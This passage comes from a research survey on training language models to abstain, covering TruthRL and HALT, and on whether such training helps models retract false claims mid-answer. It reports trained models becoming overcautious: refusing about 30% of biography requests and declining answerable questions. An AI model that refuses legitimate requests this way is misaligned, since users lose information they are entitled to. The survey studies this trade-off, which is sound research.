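Here r₀ is the original model's error rate. G_ans is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong.

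Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a method answers 70 and withholds 30. If 24 of the withheld answers were wrong and the method corrects 5 others, 11 errors remain and the risk is 11/70, or 15.7%. Without the corrections, the risk would be 16/70, or 22.9%, even though the method withholds the same answers.

Across nine combinations of models and datasets, 84.3% of TruthRL's refusals were on questions the original model had got wrong. Semantic entropy, an outside estimator applied to the original model's answers, reached 84.6% at the same coverage. TruthRL still had lower risk because it gave more correct answers. By this measure, its training taught the models little about when to decline beyond what an outside estimator could provide.

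At matched coverage, accuracy training followed by a probe had 1.5 points lower risk than TruthRL on average, and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B, where its risk was 5.05 points lower. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was lower by an average of 0.3 points. These results suggest that the simpler method is competitive with TruthRL, but not that it is reliably better.

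The comparison also suggests that models don't closely follow the incentive in the scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with scores of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for declining, which should make guessing worthwhile above a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of being right, respectively. But coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations. For Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, it was 79.1%, 78.1% and 76.7%. A threshold outside the model is much easier to adjust than one set through these scores.

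These questions all have short answers, whereas a biography makes many claims. With a single score for the whole biography, the software would have to either show the false claim about Bergen or withhold the true sentences too. To withhold only the false claim, it would need a score for each claim, which the live detectors provide.

### Scoring short and long answers together

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B on both kinds of answer. For short questions, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0.1, a wrong answer 0, and a response in the wrong format −0.2.

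Both models became very cautious, even with a reward of only 0.1 for refusing. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, and its correct answers fell from 2.7% to 0.7%. After training, it was right about 12% of the time when it did answer. In MiMo's training, wrong answers to trivia questions fell sharply in the first 40 steps, and most of the gain in correct answers came later.

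In the two parts of the long-form training, the models answered questions about a long document in the prompt and open-ended questions from memory. The researchers built the second part from trivia that MiMo had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts.

Under the all-or-nothing reward described earlier, a detailed answer with no false claims earned 1 point, a bare but sufficient one earned 0.8, and any answer with an unsupported claim earned 0 or less. If a model is certain of its short answer, adding detail raises its expected reward only if there is more than an 80% chance that all of the detail is true. If it adds ten independent claims, each needs about a 97.8% chance of being true, so this reward encourages the model to stop early.

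The researchers tested the models on 100 biography requests from the FActScore benchmark. The numbers of true and false claims in the table are calculated from the published averages. The judge checked only the final answer in one version of the training, and a summary of the model's reasoning in the other.

| Model and training | Claims per answer | Accuracy of claims | True claims per answer | False claims per answer | Answers with no false claims |
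|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 11.8 | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, answer checked | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 | 2.5 | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, summary checked | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 | 1.9 | 44.2% |
| MiMo-7B, before | 19.7 | 19.1% | 3.8 | 15.9 | 1.0% |
| MiMo-7B, answer checked | 9.6 | 32.7% | 3.1 | 6.5 | 21.2% |
| MiMo-7B, summary checked | 11.3 | 27.2% | 3.1 | 8.2 | 10.0% |

When the judge checked only the answer, Qwen3-4B lost nearly half of its true claims and most of its false ones. Checking the summary worked better for Qwen, which made more true claims than before in half the space, but not for MiMo.

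In a manual check, the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography requests outright, and MiMo refused about 20%. The last column counts an answer with no claims as correct, so these refusals count as correct. If 30 of Qwen's 100 answers were refusals, only about 14 of the other 70 (20%) had no false claims. MiMo's 21.2% could be almost entirely refusals.

Wang and colleagues say that the models learned caution from the short questions and carried it over to long answers. That may be partly right, but the models were also trained on long answers, with a reward that favoured saying little. Under the judge's instructions, disclaimers need no support, so an outright refusal may have passed the factual check in long answers too. The judge also had to consider whether the answer fulfilled the request, which could have counted against refusals. Without a model trained only on the short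 questions, it is hard to tell how much of the caution in long answers came from those questions and how much from the long-answer reward.

Another experiment by the same researchers gives a reason to doubt that abstention training carries over to different kinds of tasks, since the habit it teaches can depend on one sentence in the prompt. Half of the model's training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from every test prompt, the model never refused, and its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

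They also tried two rewards to make the answers longer again. The first, given when a judge found an answer more informative than the original model's, had little effect, possibly because the original answers contained so many false claims. The second, based directly on the number of claims, did lengthen the answers but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods compared.

### Removing the parts a model gets wrong

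*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that works on parts of an answer. Its premise is that a model should practise only on content it can already produce correctly. The researchers make each training example in four steps:

1. The pretrained model writes a draft, with four sample answers as a guide.
2. Software splits the draft into fragments, which are single factual statements, steps of reasoning or lines of code.
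3. A larger model, Llama3-405B, checks the fragments against a reference, such as the person's Wikipedia article.
4. Software removes the fragments that failed, and the rest becomes the target.

The last step depends on the kind of answer. In biographies, the researchers treat the fragments as independent and delete only the false ones, without marking the gaps. A draft about Brandvik that includes the false fragment about Bergen becomes "Ilse Brandvik (1921–1994) was a Norwegian marine biologist. She studied in Oslo and later mapped cold-water coral reefs along the coast." The target includes "Unsure from here" only if every fragment in the draft was false.

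In mathematics, medicine and programming, HALT assumes that each fragment of an answer builds on earlier ones. It therefore replaces the first false fragment, and everything after it, with "Unsure from here". HALT's standard examples thus show a model stopping partway through an answer, before the false step, and never show what to write after a mistake.

A threshold, α, sets how cautious the model becomes. The researchers sample several drafts, rank them from least to most accurate, and use the one at position α. A lower α selects a worse draft, which leaves fewer fragments after deletion. For Daniel the Stylite, an α of 0.4 leaves only the date of his death. At 0.6, the target also includes his approximate birth year and the fact that he was a Christian saint, and 0.8 adds his feast day. Each setting requires training a separate model.

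With α at 0.4, the researchers trained one Llama3-70B model on all four subjects. Correctness, the share of the model's fragments that were true, was 87%, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. Completeness, the number of true fragments divided by the number that a full answer needs, fell. According to the abstract, the model kept 53% of the completeness of standard fine-tuning, but the introduction lists completeness as 51%, and the results section lists an average of 25%. The 53% and 25% figures are consistent if standard fine-tuning reached about 47% completeness.

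On that reading, a standard answer that needed ten fragments would contain roughly 4.7 true ones and 4.5 false ones, compared with 2.5 true and 0.4 false in HALT's answer. The model loses almost half of its true statements in removing about nine in ten of its false ones.

A shorter answer might be more accurate even if the model could not identify which parts were false. To test this, the researchers cut fragments from the end of answers until the average length matched HALT's. They also trained a model to either answer in full or decline completely. The table gives Llama3-70B's F1 scores, which combine correctness with completeness.

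| Training | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Cutting from the end | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Answering fully or declining | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| HALT | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

HALT's choice of what to omit clearly helped in biographies. In medicine, cutting from the end did about as well. In the other subjects, HALT made answers more correct but less complete, and the combined score did not improve. The benefit in biographies also depended on the model. Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B scored slightly lower with HALT than with standard fine-tuning, perhaps because only about 6% of the fragments in their drafts were true, leaving little to train on.

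### Labelling doubtful parts instead of removing them

A variant called Add-On HALT keeps the false fragments and labels the first one, and everything after it, "Uncertain". The researchers used it for mathematics, medicine and programming, but not for biographies, where a model could add uncertain statements without limit.

The position of the label matters, but *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* has no example showing whether the label comes before or after the fragment, and the description fits both. For example, if a draft calculates what fraction of a rectangle a triangle covers and gets the last step wrong, the label could come before or after that step.

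| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Draft | "The triangle's area is 20. The rectangle's area is 40. The fraction is 20." |
| Standard HALT | "The triangle's area is 20. The rectangle's area is 40. Unsure from here." |
| Label before | "The triangle's area is 20. The rectangle's area is 40. Uncertain: The fraction is 20." |
| Label after | "The triangle's area is 20. The rectangle's area is 40. The fraction is 20. (Uncertain)" |

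If the label comes before the step, it is a hedge, and the model makes the same decision as in standard HALT but then continues. If the label comes after it, the model can use the finished step to judge whether that step is wrong, and the label is a flag. Add-On HALT would then be the only method here that trains a model to mark its own false statements unprompted.

Even then, the model would only have to judge where the first false fragment in each answer is. Every later fragment gets the same label, whether or not it is false, so the model can continue the pattern. Unless the researchers masked the false fragments, the training would also make the model more likely to write them.

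Correctness rose about as much as with standard HALT when the researchers scored only the unlabelled fragments. When they ignored the labels, completeness stayed close to that of standard fine-tuning. The labels therefore identified many of the false fragments, and users could still read the whole solution.

### Refusals, omissions and early stops

Abstention training can change a long answer in three ways. Each keeps out the false birthplace, but they differ in what other information the reader loses.

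| Change | What the model writes about Brandvik | What the reader loses or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole refusal | "I don't know." | Her profession, dates and work as well as the birthplace |
| Fewer claims | "Ilse Brandvik (1921–1994) was a Norwegian marine biologist. She mapped cold-water coral reefs." | Some true details, and any sign that the model left something out |
| Earlier stop | "Ilse Brandvik (1921–1994) was a Norwegian marine biologist. Unsure from here." | Every true sentence that would have followed the birthplace |

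Shorter biographies reduced Qwen3-4B's average number of claims more than refusals did. Refusing 30% of requests and writing the rest at the original length would have lowered the average from 16.6 claims to 11.6, but the actual average was 5.2 when the judge checked only the answer. If that average includes the refusals and the 30% applies to this version, the biographies it wrote contained about 7.4 claims each.

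An early stop is the easiest change to interpret, because the text includes a statement that the model is unsure. It suits a calculation, where the steps after an error are often useless. In a biography it can lose useful information, since a model that can't reliably give Brandvik's birthplace may still be reliable about her reefs. HALT's silent deletions keep that information, but a reader can't tell whether the birthplace is missing because the model was unsure or because the biography was short.

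## Whether abstention training lets a model back out partway

Refusing entirely, omitting the claim or stopping early keeps a false birthplace out of Brandvik's biography, but doesn't remove one the model has already written. Abstention training also doesn't prevent every mistake. Llama3.1-8B still answered 20.5% of factual questions wrongly after training with TruthRL.

A direct test would start an abstention-trained model's answer with a false claim, or wait for the model to make one, and count how often the model takes it back. Searches of the literature found no such test, although one may exist.

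The closest result comes from general-purpose models. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compares how often models abstain when they have and haven't made a confident claim in an earlier turn. When the evidence was neutral, the earlier claim lowered abstention by 31.9 percentage points in Google's Gemma and by 6.7 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss. When a user insisted on the claim instead, gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often. But the two prompts also differed in wording. The user's prompt asked for confirmation, so a reply that the model couldn't confirm the claim counted as abstention.

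The drop in abstention suggests that a claim in the model's own turn makes the model less likely to abstain. It doesn't show how often the models withdrew the claim, because a model that replaced the claim with the right answer would also have abstained less.

### Declining, stopping and withdrawing

Abstention training could improve three abilities, and a model might have any one of them without the others.

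| Ability | What the model has to judge | What it writes about Brandvik | Training that practises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining at the start | Whether it can answer the question | "I don't know." | "I don't know" targets, TruthRL |
| Stopping before the next doubtful claim | Whether what it would write next is likely to be true | "Ilse Brandvik was a Norwegian marine biologist. Unsure from here." | HALT |
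| Withdrawing a claim | Whether something already in the answer is false | "She was born in Bergen. That birthplace is wrong." | Fine-tuning on retractions |

Stopping partway through an answer does not withdraw what the model has already written. If the model gives a false birthplace, "Bergen", and then writes "Unsure from here", a reader could reasonably take the doubt to apply only to what would have come next.

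*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a method with the same limitation. It adds a special token, ⊥, that the model can choose at any point. Choosing it ends the text at once and triggers a fallback such as a refusal. The model earns a fixed reward r⊥ for stopping, and otherwise earns a reward for the finished answer. To maximise its expected reward, it should stop whenever

expected reward for continuing < r⊥

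The reward for abstaining, r⊥, is the same whether the text so far is true or false. That is reasonable for hidden reasoning, which the software can discard, but the reader of a streamed biography would already have seen "Bergen" by the time the model abstained.

A model can also decline after some reasoning. The prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tells the model to reason first and then give "I don't know" as its final answer if it isn't confident. The model may consider an answer such as Bergen, reject it and decline before the visible answer begins. This is closer to withdrawing a claim than a refusal based on the question alone, but the model still decides before the reader has seen a claim.

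### Reasons to expect no transfer

The simplest reason to doubt that abstention training lets a model back out partway is the training examples. Those in R-Tuning and HALT don't show a model withdrawing a false claim. Neither do those in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), which puts helpful or misleading passages in the prompt but still sets the target to either a correct answer or a refusal.

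Safety training has a similar pattern. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that most refusals in a safety-tuning dataset begin by declining and then give the reason.

Models may also decide whether to decline before they write anything. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They sorted the possible first tokens into those that usually begin a refusal and all the rest, then calculated

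Δ = highest score among answering tokens − highest score among refusing tokens

If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched the behaviour of the whole answer in 97.6% of cases. So at most 2.4% of answers began one way and ended the other, and some of the mismatches may be misclassified first tokens.

The researchers traced Δ to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model's attention heads and other sublayers. Components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that favour refusing acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision, so on average the models leaned towards answering 27% of the questions that had no answer.

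Abstention training probably shifts this balance, since its target answers differ from ordinary ones starting at the first token. This is an inference, because Nguyen and colleagues studied ordinary chat models. It is also unclear whether the same components matter after a false claim. The researchers report that the components' activity tracks reversals partway through an answer, but they describe what happens while the model is writing as only partly characterised.

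Uncertainty about a question also seems to have little to do with retraction. Yang and Jia sampled five answers to each birthplace question from Llama3.1-8B, calculated the entropy of the answers, and tested whether it predicted which answers the model would retract. The AUC was 0.505, about the same as guessing. Two measures for individual answers did little better, with AUCs of 0.518 for the entropy of the answer's tokens and 0.533 for how rarely the same answer appeared among the five samples.

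Abstention training may teach a model to act on much the same kind of uncertainty that semantic entropy measures. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed withholding finished answers, found that refusals based on semantic entropy were about as accurate as TruthRL's. If TruthRL relies on a similar signal, it may have little effect on retraction. This evidence is only suggestive, because two methods can be equally accurate while refusing different questions.

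After a false claim, the model is also in a situation that its abstention training didn't cover, and learned caution can depend heavily on context. *PhantomFill* (2026) reports that models' rate of inventing information for unanswerable fields rose from 2% to 100% when the output format required an answer. A half-written biography creates a similar requirement. "She was born in" has to be followed by a place, and after "Bergen", the reader expects to hear what she did next. No one appears to have tested whether unfinished prose has the same effect as a form.

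Abstention training may also work best on the errors a model is least able to retract. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on what a model has learned about a subject from those that don't. The researchers trained LLaMA to refuse using 1,000 hallucinations that didn't draw on such knowledge, along with 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. It then refused 82% of test questions that led to the same kind of hallucination, but only 28% of those that led to the other kind. Training on hallucinations that did draw on learned knowledge produced refusals on only 33% of new questions of that kind.

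Calling Hillary Clinton a New Yorker is probably an example of the first kind, because the model has plenty of information about her, including her actual birthplace. A guess about Brandvik is probably an example of the second. Retraction is more feasible for the first kind, because the model has something to check the claim against, but training to refuse generalised poorly to that kind. Classifying the two examples this way is an inference, but if it is right, a model could become much better at declining without becoming better at retracting.

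### Reasons to expect some transfer

Abstention and retraction both depend on telling true claims from false ones. Fine-tuning on retractions made the truth probe more accurate on Llama, and Yang and Jia conclude that the correctness labels in training data shape a model's internal belief. Abstention training also uses correctness labels, so it might make that belief more accurate too. The model could then retract more often without being trained to.

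The first part of this argument rests on an experiment, but extending it to abstention training is an inference. One important difference is that retraction training labels a specific claim, such as "Hillary Clinton", while most abstention training bases the label on whether the model can answer the question. The padding version of R-Tuning could even blur the model's belief, because it attaches "I am unsure" to correct answers.

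TruthRL doesn't seem to have improved the model's judgement much. Its advantage over an outside estimator came mainly from better answers, with a net gain equal to about 5% of the questions it answered. But that comparison covered decisions about whole questions, so it doesn't rule out a change in the reading just after a claim.

Reinforcement learning can make a model's confidence less useful. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only for accuracy, its answers improved, but the confidence signals it could express, such as P(True), often became considerably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe that the researchers refitted after training held up better, so the information apparently remained in the activations. Abstention rewards might keep the expressed signals from getting worse, but the researchers didn't measure those signals after TruthRL.

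The argument from reinforcement learning depends on the model's practice with its own wrong answers, not on belief. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a response 1 point if it is correct or openly expresses uncertainty, and 0 if it is wrong. With this reward, Qwen3-8B learned to abstain mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on one set and from 49.4% to 60.9% on another.

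Suppose the model writes "Bergen, but I'm not sure that's right." If the scorer counts this as expressing uncertainty, it gets the same reward as "I don't know", and training could reinforce retracting an answer as well as declining to give one. If the scorer grades only the city, the response gets no reward. The selective abstention is an experimental result, but the effect on retraction is a guess about how such a reward would work.

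Even with a suitable reward, reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already produces sometimes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on medical multiple-choice questions, raising the reward for declining cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3% and moved a small Granite model from almost never declining to always declining. On open-ended questions, however, reinforcement learning alone failed to reduce hallucinations, mainly because the original models said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it. Retractions partway through an answer could be even rarer, which would make them harder to train this way.

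Abstention training that includes hidden reasoning may be the most promising way to teach a model to back out partway through an answer. A model that considers a possible answer, such as Bergen, rejects it and then declines to answer has practised abandoning its own claim. If declining scores better than a wrong answer, training also makes that reasoning more likely. But the model might still abandon claims only in its hidden reasoning and not in its visible answer, as often happens with corrections.

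Some evidence shows transfer in the opposite direction, where training a model to handle errors also helps it avoid them. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B to deal with claims that a probe had marked as doubtful. The training rewarded good retractions and corrections, which the model wrote in a separate context when the software prompted it. When the trained model then wrote long answers without any interventions, it hallucinated 10% less than the original. It made almost as many claims (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6), so it hadn't simply become more cautious.

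This shows that practice at one ability can improve another, but not that the reverse is true. A model that can judge whether a particular claim is false has a reason not to make it, but a model may be able to judge whether a question is too hard without being able to tell which of its claims is wrong.

### An experiment to settle the question

The simplest useful experiment would compare a base model with two versions of it, one trained to abstain and the other trained to retract. Each of the three would write biographies from three starting points.

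| Start of the answer | What the experimenters measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How often the model declines, and how often it retracts claims of its own |
| A true claim, such as "Ilse Brandvik was born in Tromsø." | How often it wrongly retracts the claim, and whether it stops before later errors |
| A false claim, such as "Ilse Brandvik was born in Bergen." | How often it retracts the claim, and how many later claims are false |

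The free start first checks whether the abstention training worked. If the abstention-trained version doesn't decline more often than the base version, the rest of the experiment can't measure transfer. The prefilled starts give every version the same errors, whereas the free start produces different errors in each. Suppose that, from a free start, the base version makes 100 false claims, 60 of them with low confidence. The abstention-trained version might decline to make those 60, leaving the 40 made with high confidence. It could then retract a smaller share of its errors even if its ability to retract had not changed.

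Those errors should be mistakes that the base version makes, because injected errors can be easier to notice. The experimenters should also separate claims that the model can refute in a new conversation from claims that it can't. The model should retract the first kind and flag the second, for example by saying "I am not certain of that birthplace". Abstention training gives a model practice at expressing ignorance, so it seems more likely to produce flags than retractions, and the experimenters should count the two separately.

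Two further controls would help. The first is a version of the model trained only for accuracy on the same questions. Abstention training can improve a model's answers, so a rise in retraction might come from better factual recall instead of from learning to decline. The second is to run every test with and without an instruction to say "I don't know", because prompt wording can affect how often a model declines.

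A truth probe could also show where any transfer from abstention training to retraction happens. If the training makes the probe better at separating true claims from false ones just after they are stated, but retractions don't increase, the model represents more of its errors internally without retracting them. If neither changes, the training hasn't affected the part of the process that retraction depends on. The experimenters should use both the original probe and one refitted to each version of the model, because training can change how the activations represent the same information.

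A small laboratory could do this work. Yang and Jia ran all their probing, steering and fine-tuning on a single graphics card, and their retraction training used fewer than 2,000 examples for each kind of question. Researchers could also start with models already trained to abstain. *DeclineCraft* (2026) evaluates Abstain-R1 and two Trust-Align models, which learned to answer only from documents supplied in the prompt. Prefilling these models' answers would be a pilot study that needs no new training, although none of the three was designed for biographies.

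### Telling transfer from general doubt

A model that doubts everything will retract many false claims, so higher recall alone wouldn't demonstrate transfer. The experiment also needs to measure how well the model separates false claims from true ones. One standard measure is

separation = z(share of false claims retracted) − z(share of true claims retracted)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A model that retracts true and false claims equally often has a separation of 0. If a model only becomes more willing to retract, both percentages rise and the separation stays about the same.

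Every number in the next table is invented, including the totals of 1,000 false starts and 1,000 true ones. The last column shows the number of claims made after a false start. The last four rows are possible outcomes for the abstention-trained version.

| Version and outcome (invented numbers) | Declines at the start | False claims retracted (recall) | True claims retracted | Precision | Separation | Later false claims |
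|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 10% | 1% | 91% | 1.0 | 3 of 15 |
| Retraction-trained | 5% | 70% | 7% | 91% | 2.0 | 2 of 15 |
| Abstention-trained: no transfer | 40% | 10% | 1% | 91% | 1.0 | 1.6 of 8 |
| Abstention-trained: transfer | 40% | 40% | 4% | 91% | 1.5 | 1.2 of 8 |
| Abstention-trained: lower threshold | 40% | 40% | 9.7% | 80% | 1.0 | 1.2 of 8 |
| Abstention-trained: general doubt | 40% | 40% | 36% | 53% | 0.1 | 1.6 of 8 |

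In each of the last three rows, recall rises from 10% to 40%, so a test using only false claims would show the same success for all three. But with general doubt, the model retracts true claims nearly as often as false ones, and its precision is close to the 50% that random retraction would give on a balanced test.

The lower threshold is harder to recognise, because 80% precision looks respectable. The model has only become readier to retract, and is no better than the base version at identifying false claims. This could still be useful, since base models leave so many errors uncorrected, but the benefit depends on how many claims are true. In a biography with 3 false and 17 true claims, the model would make about 1.2 correct retractions and 1.6 mistaken ones. Genuine transfer would produce the same 1.2 correct retractions but only 0.7 mistaken ones, while general doubt would produce about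 6 mistaken ones.

The number of later false claims can mislead in a similar way. The version with no transfer makes about half as many as the base version, but only because it writes about half as much. In both versions, 20% of later claims are false. The experimenters therefore need to count all later claims as well as the false ones.

A retraction can also improve what comes after it, which complicates the comparison. When Prasad and colleagues left interventions in the running text, hallucinations fell by 58% overall, and 35 of those 58 points came from fewer hallucinations later in the answer. The answers also contained about 7% fewer claims than the original model's. Much of the effect remained even when the untrained model wrote the interventions, so the later improvement might come from having retractions in the text rather than from better judgement about each new claim.

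Existing results make general doubt a realistic concern. When Nguyen and colleagues moderately amplified the components that favour refusing, the rate of wrongly answering unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the rate of wrongly declining answerable ones rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models declined more often but became hardly any better at choosing when to decline. The same formula, applied to these averages, gives a separation of about 1.0 before the change and 1.1 after it.

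*DeclineCraft* found a similar trade-off in models trained to abstain. They correctly declined more questions but attempted fewer of those they could have answered, roughly as other models did when they became more cautious. Answer accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5% in the larger Trust-Align model and from 49.1% to 44.9% in Abstain-R1. The larger fall is partly due to the benchmark, which accepts answers from memory, whereas Trust-Align learned to decline whenever the documents didn't contain the answer.

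With 1,000 false starts for each version, the experiment could just detect a rise in recall from 10% to 13%, which is about two standard errors. Measuring mistaken retractions requires at least as many true claims, because the invented results distinguish transfer from a lower threshold by whether the model withdraws 40 or 97 of 1,000 true claims.
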